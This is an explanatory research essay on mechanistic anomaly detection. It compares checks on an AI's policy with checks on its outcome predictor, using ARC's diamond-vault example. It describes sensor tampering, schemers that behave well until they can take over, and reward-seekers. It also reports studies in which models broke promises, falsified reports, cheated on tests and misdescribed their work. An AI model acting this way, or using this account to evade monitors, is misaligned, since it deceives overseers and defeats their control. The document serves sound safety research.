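# Anomaly detection on outcome predictors rather than on the acting policy

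## The vault example and what it means to ask for the usual reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection is a proposed way of overseeing AI systems whose work people cannot fully check. A detector raises a flag when a model produces its output through a different internal process than usual, even if the input and output both look normal. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does mostly theoretical research on keeping powerful AI systems in line with human intentions, set out the idea in 2022. The idea grew out of an earlier puzzle about an AI that guards a diamond. One version takes each proposed action as given and examines the model that predicts the action's outcome, rather than the part of the AI that chooses actions.

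Ordinary anomaly detection is much older. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2023), the ARC researcher Mark Xu explained it with the example of a widget factory. The owners cannot say exactly what a bad widget is, but they know that the average widget is good. So they measure every widget and hold back any that is more than a few standard deviations from the mean on two or more measurements. ARC is concerned with systems that produce reasoning and plans instead of widgets, where the harm may be something nobody can measure.

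### A diamond, some cameras and a robber

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described a building, the SmartVault, that holds a diamond and many sensors and actuators. Used in the right combination, the actuators can stop even a very sophisticated robber. The owner can watch the room on camera but does not know how to work the actuators, so the owner has an AI operate them.

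The AI has three parts. A policy proposes actions (in the 2021 version, a search procedure did this). An outcome predictor takes recent camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the cameras will show if the vault carries out that sequence. A judge looks at the predicted images and decides whether the diamond still seems to be there. People can do the judging at first, and a model can learn to imitate their verdicts. Many of the action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, but the owner can still evaluate them by their predicted results. This makes the design attractive, because the AI may find defences that no human would have thought of. Xu told Filan that the diamond is always a metaphor for a human who is happy, healthy and alive.

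The weakness is that the judge sees only images. Suppose a robber is on the way and the policy has two plans. The first drops a steel door in front of the robber. The second lets the robber take the diamond and feeds the cameras a recording of the diamond. An accurate predictor outputs the same picture for both plans, so the judge gives them the same score. The second plan is sensor tampering, which means making the measurements look good without making the result good.

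The choice then depends on something else, such as which plan is cheaper or which one the search reaches first. Xu's example was a vault with five levers, each of which costs a dollar to flip. The first three together build a wall that stops the robber, while the fourth and fifth each turn on one of two sensors directly. Protecting the diamond costs three dollars and faking its protection costs two, so a search for the cheapest plan that turns on both sensors will flip the last two levers and lose the diamond. This failure involves no malice, and a better predictor does not prevent it, because it predicts the results of faking the sensor readings as accurately as those of building the wall.

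An owner might respond by installing more cameras. Christiano and colleagues thought this sensible but did not want to rely on it. A sufficiently sophisticated plan may defeat the extra sensors, and an owner who has to keep adding them to protect the diamond from the security system itself is in an unstable position. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* adds that hardening the measurements bit by bit can produce a system that works well for a long time and then fails abruptly and catastrophically. According to the same post, removing the explicit search would not remove the danger, because a trained policy may contain its own predictor and use it to choose actions.

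The owner could also try asking the AI. A predictor that correctly forecasts what a camera will show after someone has tampered with it must account for the tampering somewhere in its calculation. ARC calls the task of extracting such information "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. The natural first attempt is to give the predictor a second output that answers questions like "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", and to train that output on cases where people are sure of the answer. But two different ways of answering agree on all of those cases. One translates the predictor's internal representation of the vault into human terms. The other works out what a person who watched the video would believe, so it answers "yes" when the video is a convincing fake. The training labels come from people watching videos, so training on them gives the predictor no reason to prefer the first way. Mechanistic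 anomaly detection tries to avoid this problem by not requiring an answer in human terms.

### Explanations

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (Paul Christiano, 2022) starts from a collection of situations in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and really does. This is a trusted set, meaning a set of cases where people have grounds to believe that results that look good are good, or nearly always are. The owner might build one by having the vault run by a weak AI whose plans people can follow from start to finish. Xu mentioned an even weaker candidate, a policy with random, untrained weights, which could not hack a whole array of sensors. The method can still work with a few bad cases in the set if their share stays below some small known bound.

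On the trusted set, the predictor outputs millions of pixels that together show a diamond. The views from different camera angles agree, and the diamond stays the same from one moment to the next. Pixels that varied at random would never follow this pattern, so it needs an explanation.

One historical explanation is that training pushed the predictor to match reality, and in reality there was a diamond. Christiano sets this aside because, after training, the predictor's behaviour depends only on its weights and inputs, so those alone should be enough to explain the pattern. Here, "explanation" means an account of why a model shows a certain regularity, in terms of its weights and inputs. The explanation will differ from model to model. A simple predictor might represent the world as a set of lasting objects, one of which is a diamond. A more detailed one might simulate light reflecting off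 atoms, so that the diamond's permanence is a complicated consequence of a stable arrangement of atoms. A computer must be able to test whether the explanation covers a new case, even if humans can't read it.

The usual reason, which ARC calls "the normal reason", is the mechanism that explains the regularity on the trusted set. In the vault, that mechanism is a diamond sitting on the pedestal and the cameras picking up the light coming off it.

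Much of this is still aspiration. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the work into defining "explanation" precisely, finding explanations for the behaviours that matter, and checking whether a particular instance of a behaviour happens because of a given explanation. According to the paper, the plan is most likely to fail at finding explanations. Christiano's 2022 post had two candidates for the precise definition. The first was heuristic argument, reasoning that estimates a quantity without proving anything and stays open to correction. The second was causal scrubbing, a technique from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research for testing a hypothesis about a model's internal workings.

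The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) reported that nobody had managed to turn the hope behind mechanistic anomaly detection into a mathematically well-defined conjecture. ARC had mostly set the topic aside while it worked on explanations. Christiano (2026) writes in *Returning to ARC* that the bottleneck is probably finding explanations at all, and that ARC had not recently spent much time on using them to define what an AI should aim for. "Reason" and "mechanism" therefore remain informal terms, which ARC has mostly explained by example.

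### One picture from two mechanisms

In the most useful of these examples, a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of the video, so the image does not change. On the trusted set, the image stayed the same because light at different moments bounced off a nearly unchanging configuration of atoms. That explanation does not apply to the theft, where the configuration changed completely and the image stayed the same only because the robber had noted what the diamond looked like and made an object that reflects light in the same way.

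The Alignment Research Center's 2022 post also considers a replica with every atom in the same position as in the original, and even this would fall outside the usual explanation. A diamond's atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances cannot dislodge them, but here someone engineered an enormous disturbance to leave everything as it was. An owner might not mind having a perfect replica, but the detector should still flag the swap because it tests only how the picture came about. Christiano suggests defining stealing so that nothing the robber did counts as stealing the diamond if it still appears on camera for the usual reason.

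The detector examines the predictor's calculation, not the vault. If that calculation contains no trace of the swap, the detector cannot find it.

### The definition

In general terms, the problem involves a function f that combines an AI model with some property of the model's output and returns a number for each input x. In the vault, x could be a situation together with a proposed action, and f(x) could be 1 if the predicted images show the diamond and 0 if they do not. Over the trusted set D, f varies around its mean, E[f]. For a new input x*, mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to determine how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the usual reasons, the ones that explain why f varies on D, and how much comes from something new.

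Suppose the diamond is in the vault in half of the trusted cases, and the cameras show it in exactly those cases, so E[f] is 0.5. For a new action, the predictor forecasts a diamond on camera, so f(x*) is 1 and the difference to explain is 0.5. On the trusted set, the mechanism that separated full vaults from empty ones was that the diamond was present and light from it reached the camera. This mechanism accounts for all of the 0.5 if the action drops the steel door, and none of it if the action plays a recording over an empty pedestal. Real models will rarely be this simple, because many partial mechanisms may contribute at once, and ARC's procedure for scoring a new case has to search among combinations of them.

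This differs from looking for odd inputs. An input can be unlike anything in the trusted set while the model processes it in the usual way. Xu gave Filan the example of a network that has learned to add and then receives two numbers larger than any it has seen. If it adds them by the same procedure as before, the detector should not flag the input. The reverse also happens, when an innocuous-looking input sets off an unusual process inside the model. Looking for odd outputs helps even less in the vault example, because tampering makes the output look ordinary.

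The Alignment Research Center's post on distinguishing mechanisms uses the Fermat test, a quick check for whether a number n is prime, as an example of one output with two sources that can be clearly distinguished. The test picks a random number a smaller than n, raises a to the power n, divides by n, and passes n if the remainder is a. Every prime passes, but so do certain composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, whichever a is picked. A prime passes because it has no smaller factors except 1. The smallest Carmichael number, 561 (3 × 11 × 17), passes because 2, 10 and 16, each one less than a factor, all happen to divide 560.

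The intermediate steps of the Fermat test can separate the two cases, although its result does not. With a = 2 and n = 561, the power 2²⁸⁰ leaves a remainder of 1, while its square root, 2¹⁴⁰, leaves 67. For a prime, the only remainders whose square leaves 1 are 1 and n − 1, so the 67 shows that 561 is composite. The Rabin-Miller test uses this fact. It is an encouraging precedent for looking inside a calculation, but a limited one, because mathematicians had to discover the better test and Christiano saw no obvious way to derive it automatically from the weaker one.

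### The same action, two verdicts

The definition doesn't specify f, and there is more than one choice for an AI that acts. A policy check builds f from the policy's decision and is used to examine why the policy chose the action. An outcome check takes the action as given and builds f from the predictor and the judge, to examine why the action is predicted to look good.

A check on the policy and a check on the predicted outcome can disagree. Filan described to Xu a case in which the devil appears and will let the diamond stay safe only if the AI wins a game of chess. Until then the AI had protected the diamond by building walls. Thinking about chess is new to it, so a policy check may well flag the decision to play. But if the AI wins, the diamond is on the pedestal, and the cameras show it because it is there. Xu said ARC wants the diamond to appear on camera for the normal reason but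 to be there for any reason. An outcome check targets this more directly, although Xu granted that a simple version might still treat the chess game as a new mechanism.

Disagreement in the other direction matters more for safety, and it depends on what motivates the policy. A reward-seeker is a policy that chooses whatever it expects to be scored highest, by whatever means. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes the classic case as an AI that wants high reward on the current episode, the set of actions that share one reward. A schemer is a policy that behaves well in training in order to gain power later for its own goals. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) gives the example of an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run and therefore seeks influence once developers deploy it. In *Returning to ARC*,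 Christiano considers it quite possible that training will produce one or the other, and that either could lead to takeover attempts.

A reward-seeker in the vault example may switch from building walls to faking the camera feed without changing its motive, so a check on its policy could pass the fake. But the predicted camera picture would now be produced in a new way. The practical question is whether a detector that examines the predicted result instead of the policy's choice would catch such systems' harmful plans, and how many harmless plans it would also stop.

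## Why a check on the agent's own reasons may pass a reward-seeker

The argument for a policy check assumes an AI that behaves well until some condition changes. A detector that examines the AI's decisions might notice the change before anyone sees the effects. In theory, this works best when the bad behaviour is triggered by a test result that never occurred in training. It works less well for a reward-seeker, because its motive never changes.

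### A test that never changes in training

Filan described to Xu an agent with a fixed plan to play nice each day until day 50, and then take over the world. Every day the agent looks up the date and takes the action planned for that day. Filan doubted that the takeover would count as a mechanistic anomaly, since the agent consults the same plan on day 50 as on day 3.

Xu replied with a case in which the developers train the agent only up to day 40 and then deploy it until day 60. Part of the agent would attack from day 50 onwards, so any explanation of its good behaviour in training has to include the fact that the test "is it before day 50?" always returned true. On day 50 the test returns false, that step of the explanation no longer holds, and the detector raises a flag without having to predict what the agent will do next. Xu hoped to apply this method to anything that is constant in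 training and takes a new value in deployment.

A trained network is unlikely to contain such a tidy test. The Alignment Research Center's 2022 post on mechanistic anomaly detection gives a less tidy example, in which a network trained to predict videos ends up choosing whatever output it expects to lead to the most paperclips. In training, it concludes that it must predict accurately to survive. In deployment, it decides that wrong answers would lead to more paperclips by helping a robot rebellion. Both behaviours use the same parts of the network, but the outputs vary for different reasons. In training, they vary with the network's beliefs about the videos while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed, whereas in deployment they vary with what would help the rebellion. Christiano hoped a detector could pick up this difference.

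In the comments on that post, Vikrant Varma objected that deceptive reasoning might be one of the causes of the good training behaviour, for example because the model has read about anomaly detection. An explanation of the training behaviour would then include the deception, so deception in deployment would not be new. Christiano answered that the detector does not have to use the whole explanation. Suppose the model considers on every input whether to tell the truth or turn on its overseers, and in training it always decides to tell the truth. Replacing that decision with the constant "tell the truth" would not change the model's behaviour on the training set, so a partial explanation can treat the decision as fixed and still account for all of that behaviour. When the model later decides to lie, the partial explanation predicts a true answer, and the detector flags the mismatch.

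The rule is to flag a new case if some partial explanation covers nearly all of the training behaviour but not that case, even if other explanations cover both. Christiano expected the rule to handle stranger failures too, such as an honest predictor that suspects it is in a simulation and, at a few key moments, expects the simulators to introduce errors. This model has no hostile goal, but its predictions would go wrong because of a conclusion that had never affected them before.

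### An unchanged motive

Filan objected that an explanation general enough to cover a person learning a new game would also cover an AI that is "always just waiting until you can take over". A person learning chess has to think about tempo and position for the first time, but in a very general sense reasons as before. Similarly, the AI behaves well when it has to wait and attacks when it can, and the same general explanation fits it equally well at both times. Xu called this "an extremely valid objection".

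The objection applies closely to a schemer, because "it does whatever gains it the most power" explains both its good behaviour in training and its later attack. The trusted set would then consist of a schemer's behaviour from the start, and the detector would have to pick out one new fact, that an attack can now succeed. If the schemer had also committed small, unnoticed acts of sabotage in training, even acting against its developers would not be new.

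A schemer may still be easier to catch than a reward-seeker. Redwood Research points out that a schemer must also reason that it should seek reward only as long as this serves its long-term goal. In training, seeking reward always serves that goal, so the part about stopping is never used and might even disappear. If it survives, it resembles the day-50 test, and a partial explanation can hold it at its training value. A reward-seeker has no such unused part, because it seeks reward both before and after deployment, and only the action that brings the most reward changes.

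The check is most likely to work on a policy made of narrow habits. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes such a mixture, which it calls a "kludge". One motive might be to pass test cases and another to get high marks from a model that grades the AI's answers, with each active only in certain contexts. If a policy like this started to plan around its graders in general, it would be using a new process. The same post gives a reason to expect fewer such policies as training becomes more varied. A narrow habit helps only in the environments where it formed, whereas a general aim such as getting reward applies in all of them, so training strengthens the general aim more often.

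### A toy policy

The following numbers are invented for illustration. A policy chooses between honest work and tampering with the sensors, and it always takes the option with the higher predicted reward. In training the sensors are well guarded, so tampering would probably fail, but in deployment the policy has found a way around the guards.

| | Predicted reward for honest work | Predicted reward for tampering | What the policy does |
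|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.9 | 0.2 | Honest work |
| Deployment | 0.9 | 0.99 | Tampering |

The explanation that the policy takes the top-scoring option is correct for the training behaviour and covers the deployment case equally well, so a detector that relied on it would pass the tampering. A detector would flag the tampering if it relied instead on the explanation that honest work ranks first and the policy takes whatever ranks first, because that explanation covers only training.

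Christiano's rule favours the narrower explanation. Holding the score for tampering at 0.2 changes no choice in training, because 0.9 is still larger. In deployment, the fixed score again predicts honest work, but the policy tampers. This partial explanation accounts for training but fails on the new case, which is enough for the rule to flag it.

Another, more general reply to the unchanged-motive objection is that the broad explanation omits what most needs explaining. It doesn't include why honest work scored well, so it doesn't explain why the policy was honest in training. Similarly, an explanation of why an AI waiting to take over behaved well would have to include why good behaviour served its goals at the time. A sufficiently good explanation would presumably mention the AI's belief that it could not yet succeed, and this belief changes before an attack.

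This reply is convincing about what a good explanation should contain, but less reassuring about a real detector, because nobody has a definition of "explanation" that guarantees this level of detail. Even with one, the detector would have to avoid raising a flag every time a new action ranked highest.

### When the best plan changes for a harmless reason

Suppose the vault also has a magnetic lock, which was broken throughout training. Plans that used the lock scored 0.2, and dropping the steel door scored 0.9. Then someone repairs the lock, and the plan that uses it scores 0.99. If the detector holds the lock plan's score at 0.2, it predicts that the policy will drop the door. The policy uses the lock instead, so the detector raises a flag.

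As in the tampering example, an option that used to score 0.2 overtakes one that scores 0.9. A detector that uses only the policy's ranking of its options will therefore either flag both cases or pass both.

Xu recognised that if every date in training falls before 2024, then "it is before 2024" is always true in training, and the first date in 2024 looks like the day-50 test coming out false. Filan mentioned Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which argued with users who told it the year was 2023.

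Xu hoped that a good notion of mechanism would be abstract enough to ignore most novelty. An AI journalist that covers an attempted coup by describing what the cameras show is working in its usual way, even if the coup is surprising. If it starts inventing events or pretending that the coup never happened, it is working differently, and the detector should flag it. Filan then asked about an AI running the Russian military command during the coup, which would have to think about a problem it had never faced. Xu's own example was a meteor heading for Earth. People would want the AI to take drastic, unprecedented action to deflect it, but using the distraction to start a rebellion would also be drastic and unprecedented. Filan was not sure what notion of mechanism would separate the two.

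The problem is easier if deployment closely resembles training. Xu considered an AI that receives cases from one unchanging source and behaves terribly in one case out of a billion. Xu estimated that a detector with a million trusted samples could flag everything it had not seen before and still flag only about one harmless case in a million. More samples would lower that rate. This is reasonable for any one kind of rare event, but there are many kinds, and together they will set off the detector more often. The estimate also doesn't apply when deployment brings new tasks and powers, which is when a reward-seeker is most likely to discover that cheating has become its best option.

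A more varied trusted set also helps. If the lock worked in some of the trusted cases, the policy sometimes chose the lock and sometimes the door. A partial explanation then can't hold the lock plan's score fixed, because it would get those choices wrong. It can still hold the tampering score at 0.2 if the network's calculation allows the two scores to be separated. The detector would then pass the repaired lock and flag the tampering, as the owner wants.

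This is the best case for a policy check. It requires a trusted set that includes most of the harmless reasons for changing plans and in which cheating was almost never the best plan. If cheating were the best plan in a noticeable share of cases, comparing it with honest work would be part of the policy's usual reasoning. Developers could remove the cases in which the AI cheated, but only where they recognised the cheating.

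Both plans score 0.99, the lock plan because the diamond will still be there and the tampering plan because the cameras will show a recording. A detector that traces the explanation back to this difference is examining the prediction behind the choice, which is where Xu proposed to put the detector.

### Evidence that trained models seek reward

This weakness would matter less if training rarely produced reward-seekers. The most direct evidence comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. The study defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs. When the grader rewards what the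 developers want, a model that tries to please the grader behaves like one that tries to do what the developers intend. The researchers therefore changed what the models believed about the grader.

They did this by training models further on thousands of made-up news articles, memos, academic papers and other documents that described the grader's supposed preferences. They avoided putting the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognise the test and change its behaviour. An early version that changed beliefs about only one party at a time failed. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style.

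The final version sets the grader against a rival. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers feature f and the rival prefers the opposite, and another copy learns the reverse. If R is the rate at which a copy's output shows f, then

gap = R(grader prefers f, rival prefers not-f) − R(grader prefers not-f, rival prefers f).

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The main comparison used a log-odds version of the gap so that features that were already very common or rare would not distort it.

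The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of a training run for o3, a 2025 OpenAI reasoning model. The run used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores, to improve capabilities, and it included no safety training. The features were harmless coding-style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The researchers trained a separate copy of each checkpoint for every combination of three features, six pairs of parties and two directions. They tested the resulting 36 copies per checkpoint on 14 sets of coding tasks.

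On average, the models sided with the grader more as training went on. The gap stayed flat or changed comparatively little for pairs that did not include the grader, so later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to documents about anyone's preferences. The rise was clear on short Python problems and a task about keeping a promise. It was smaller and less certain on ethical dilemmas and longer programming exercises, and Højmark and colleagues did not know why.

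The promise task matters more for safety. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could finish the job only by using it. When the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and a leadership that wanted honesty, a late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time. With the preferences reversed, it did so 9% of the time. An early checkpoint broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The late checkpoint's rate was already close to 87% before it read any documents, so most of the difference came from it becoming more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A second task, in which the model had to falsify reports to avoid bad consequences, showed the same pattern.

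To test the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please a known party, and checked whether the method identified that party. It mostly did, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. The average gap in the grader's favour, measured on one coding feature, rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

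In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) failed to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. This is consistent with reward-seeking depending on the details or amount of training, although a difference in how well the models absorbed the documents could also explain the result.

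A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), gives an example of reward-seeking in a model with no instilled beliefs. A user asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, but stray metadata mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should produce an even number and answered 4.

Newer models show related signs, which Højmark and colleagues collected from the developers' and evaluators' reports. During the training of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Claude Fable 5's internal representations distinguished training environments that were easier to exploit from those that were harder, and the distinction grew as training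 continued. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

These results don't show that the models care about reward above all else, and awareness of a grader is weaker evidence than a change in behaviour. But the Fable 5 result is still discouraging for a policy check. The day-50 argument works only if the dangerous question had the same answer throughout training. If a model already distinguishes environments it can exploit from ones it can't, "can I get away with this here?" has had different answers many times. A question about taking over a data centre might still be new, but only if the network handles it separately from questions about exploiting a test.

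Researchers disagree about how often reinforcement learning should lead to reward-seeking. An agent could in principle learn what to do in each environment without representing reward. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical model in which each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about reward or does not, and practice in one environment partly carries over to others. In this model, if reasoning about reward gives an average advantage at the start and carries over at least as well as task-specific skills, adding enough different environments makes such reasoning dominate, even if it was rare at first. The post offers this as a hypothesis, and nobody has tested its assumptions on a real training run. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help with such tests.

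### Penalties for cheating

Developers can respond by penalising bad behaviour whenever they find it. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano warns that this may leave them with models that still seek reward but try harder to avoid penalties. Such a model might eventually escape human control to cheat without being penalised. The developers would then try to detect the problem, regain control and retrain the model, so a model trying to avoid penalties would have a reason to stop them. Christiano thinks the evidence of the last few years has made this failure look more likely, and sees no way for training on behaviour alone to penalise reward-seeking itself.

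Højmark and colleagues give a similar reason. A reward-seeker that correctly predicts what the grader will reward gets the same high reward as a well-intentioned model, so training has nothing to correct. When it predicts wrongly and is penalized, it may learn only what this grader rewards in this setting, and keep optimizing for the grader's approval.

Redwood Research adds that a simple reward-seeker should at first be fairly easy to notice, because it will take a reward even if that reveals what it is. But developers who keep training until these signs disappear may end up with a reward-seeker that no longer believes their tests, or with a schemer. Developers who don't train against the signs keep finding that their model is misaligned, and must choose between deploying it anyway and falling behind competitors.

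Early evidence from one of the newest models fits this worry. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports how often Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in a test environment with a tempting way to do so. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour lowered the rate from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered it only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated much less than other models across a larger set of such environments, but it still exploited a flawed programming task and misdescribed some of its own solutions. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line may have worked as a reminder to behave well, so the drop doesn't establish that the model was avoiding a penalty.

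It is also unclear how far later training undoes a reward-seeking model's reasoning about reward and how far it only masks it. In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher who had studied o3 called this the biggest question and wrote that o3's reasoning about reward was "definitely not completely undone".

If Christiano is right about penalties, a policy check must handle a harder version of the toy example. A model that has learned to avoid penalties would have predicted throughout training whether it would be caught, and acted on that prediction, cheating in some cases and working honestly in others. A partial explanation that held the prediction fixed would get many of those cases wrong, so the detector could not use it. If the model later took control of its own oversight because nobody could catch it any more, it might be making the same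 kind of prediction and acting on it in the same way as in training.

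## Which part of the system the detector examines

The repaired lock and the tampered cameras both scored 0.99, and only the prediction behind the score differed. Whether a detector can use that difference depends on which part of the AI it examines. The general definition doesn't specify which part. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), for example, defines the problem for any neural network f. In an AI that acts, f could be the part that chooses actions, the part that predicts results, or a chain of several parts.

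### Three functions in a chain

In a situation s, the vault AI works in three steps:

- The policy chooses an action: a = policy(s).
- The predictor forecasts the measurements: m = predictor(s, a).
- The judge gives a verdict: v = judge(m), which is 1 if the result looks good and 0 if it doesn't.

A detector has to explain the output of some function f, and these steps offer three main candidates.

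| Where the detector sits | f | What it includes | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone (policy check) | policy(s) | How the AI came to choose the action | What the action leads to, unless the policy works that out itself |
| All three functions | judge(predictor(s, policy(s))) | The choice, its predicted results and the verdict | Nothing in the chain |
| Predictor and judge (outcome check) | judge(predictor(s, a)) | Why this action is predicted to look good | Why the AI chose it |

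An outcome check has to cover both the judge and the predictor. The judge receives the same picture for the steel door and the recording, so the two cases differ only in the predictor's calculation. A detector on the predictor alone would have to account for too much. For example, a cat wandering through the vault changes the predicted pixels in a new way but has no bearing on the diamond. Including the judge narrows the question to why the picture shows a diamond.

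The choice of f also determines what the trusted set contains. If f includes the policy, the trusted set consists of situations in which this particular policy acted well, so somebody has to confirm that it did. Xu raised this difficulty with Filan, asking how anyone could know that the clean examples are clean if an AI always tries to make it look as if there is a diamond. Xu's tentative answer was to start from the policy with random weights and ask whether the diamond appears for the same reason under a sophisticated policy. But the two policies make different chains, and it's unclear how to carry an explanation over from one to the other. Xu thought that using a predictor instead of a policy made the problem simpler. Because the predictor takes the action as an input, the same predictor and judge can evaluate actions from a random policy, a human operator, a weak AI or a powerful one,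 and a single explanation covers them all.

When the detector examines only the outcome predictor, the trusted actions can include failures, which give it more variation to explain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a competent policy keeps the diamond on camera in 998 of 1,000 trusted situations. For the full chain, E[f] is 0.998, so a new case with f = 1 differs from the mean by only 0.002, which leaves almost nothing to attribute to any mechanism. If the trusted set instead holds 1,000 pairs of situations and actions, many of them clumsy, and the diamond stays on camera in 600, the mean is 0.6 and the difference to explain is 0.4. A detector on the full chain could avoid this problem by explaining why a diamond appears at all, instead of why f varies. The failures would still help show what the picture depends on.

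### How Xu came to leave out the policy

Early in the interview with Filan, Xu described deception and sensor tampering as two forms of one problem, a change in how the AI selects its actions. A detector for that change would examine the policy. Later, discussing the meteor example, Xu said the detector could examine only the predicted camera images and the network that decides whether they show a diamond, rather than everything the AI does.

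Filan at first thought the detector would examine real sensor readings after a disaster. Xu meant that it would examine the predictions the AI makes while still planning, and described the question as "why did our AI think that this action was a good action?" An owner can then refuse a plan before the vault carries it out.

Filan then asked whether the detector would look for anomalies in the evaluation of plans but not in their generation. Xu said this had been a slip and the detector should cover the composition of all three functions. Filan replied with the example of the devil's chess game, in which the AI's new thinking about chess would be part of f.

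Xu replied that thinking about chess might not count as a new mechanism, but called this "kind of iffy" without a clear idea of what a mechanism is. Xu also suggested dropping the policy, feeding its action to the predictor, and asking whether the diamond would appear on camera for the normal reason. This removes the planning of the chess game from f, but the predictor still has to work out that the AI will win in order to forecast a diamond on the pedestal. A good plan of a new kind can therefore still set off the detector.

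Another exchange with Filan gives a stronger reason to leave out the policy. Filan imagined an AI that is very good at getting what it wants. If it wants both sensors to show a diamond, they will, and "the AI wanted this" seems to explain both readings. Xu agreed that this kind of explanation was compelling and found the matter confusing, but answered that a mechanism has to include more detail than what the AI wants, including how the chosen action affects each sensor.

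The formula for the full chain shows why the wish is so hard to exclude. If the policy always takes the action with the best verdict, then

judge(predictor(s, policy(s))) = the maximum, over all actions a, of judge(predictor(s, a)).

The result looks good because the AI searched until it found something that would look good. This explanation applies to both the steel door and the recording. A detector might still separate them by examining why the maximum was high, but it would need the detailed explanations that a policy check needs. When the action is fixed, the search can't explain the result, so the explanation has to show how the particular lever positions produce the particular picture.

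There is also an argument for examining the policy. The Alignment Research Center's post on distinguishing mechanisms considers a predictor that forecasts a good-looking result but can't usefully distinguish a safe diamond from a faked one, much as the Fermat test passes both primes and Carmichael numbers. An anomaly detector applied to this predictor would miss the faked diamond. But if the sensors are so well protected that random actions almost never defeat them, successful tampering requires a policy that proposes actions aimed at tampering, and that policy may represent the distinction that the predictor lacks.

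Christiano was unsure of this last step. If a predictor can forecast success without separating the two mechanisms, a proposer might find successful plans without separating them either. But the primality example can't easily be adapted to proposing actions, so the two problems may differ. An owner could run both checks and stop an action if either one flags it, but would then have to deal with false alarms from both.

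### Explaining a high reward

In the talk *Heuristic Arguments* (Neyman, 2023), the ARC researcher Eric Neyman asked about reward instead of a picture. His example was a robot arm that OpenAI had tried to train to grasp a yellow ball. The arm learned to place itself in front of the camera, where it only appeared to be grasping the ball.

Neyman's detector starts with a set of inputs on which the model does exactly what people want, and searches for an explanation of why the model does so well on them. The explanation uses features of the model's activations (the numbers that its internal units produce), such as the product of three activations. When the model earns a high reward on a new input, the detector predicts the reward on that input from these features alone. If the features account for the high reward, the model is succeeding for the same reasons as before. If they don't, something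 else produced the reward and the detector flags the case.

Neyman preferred this to flagging unusual activations directly. A simple outlier test treats every direction in activation space as equally important, although some affect the model's behaviour far more than others. The sign of trouble may also be a combination of activations that no linear test would detect.

In the table's terms, this detector covers all three functions. M chooses the action, and the reward depends on what the action leads to and how a grader sees the result, so f(x) = reward(x, M(x)). The real surroundings and the real grader take the place of the predictor and the judge. But whether an arm in front of a ball looks like a grasp depends on where the camera is, and M's activations may not contain that information. A full explanation of the reward therefore needs some model of the surroundings, which is in effect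 a predictor.

M's motive is also inside f. Neyman's initial intuition was that an AI's internal activity probably differs between trying to complete a task and trying to deceive its overseers. A reward-seeker is trying to get reward in both cases. The cases differ only in how it expects to get the reward, so the detector has to find an explanation detailed enough to include that difference.

ARC has continued to describe its goal in both ways. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* presents mechanistic anomaly detection as finding inputs on which a model gets a low loss (the number that training tries to reduce) for the wrong reasons. This is close to Neyman's version. But a footnote describes the benefit as telling a universe that looks good because it is good from one that looks good because someone hacked the cameras, which is the distinction an outcome check is meant to make. The difference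 in wording may not matter much with a well-meaning policy, but with a reward-seeker it determines whether the detector also has to explain the motive.

### A planner with its own predictor

An outcome check needs a predictor, which is easiest to get from a planner that already uses one in its search, like the vault AI that Christiano and colleagues described. In the comments on the Alignment Research Center's 2022 post, Christiano confirmed that he had in mind a literal loop over every possible action, or a cleverer search of the same kind. Best-of-k selection needs less computation, because something proposes k plans and the predictor and judge rank only those.

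Such a planner is a reward-seeker by construction, since it is programmed to choose whichever action scores highest. It is also the best case for an outcome check, because the detector examines the same forecast the planner uses to choose its action. The planner therefore cannot act on predictions the detector cannot access.

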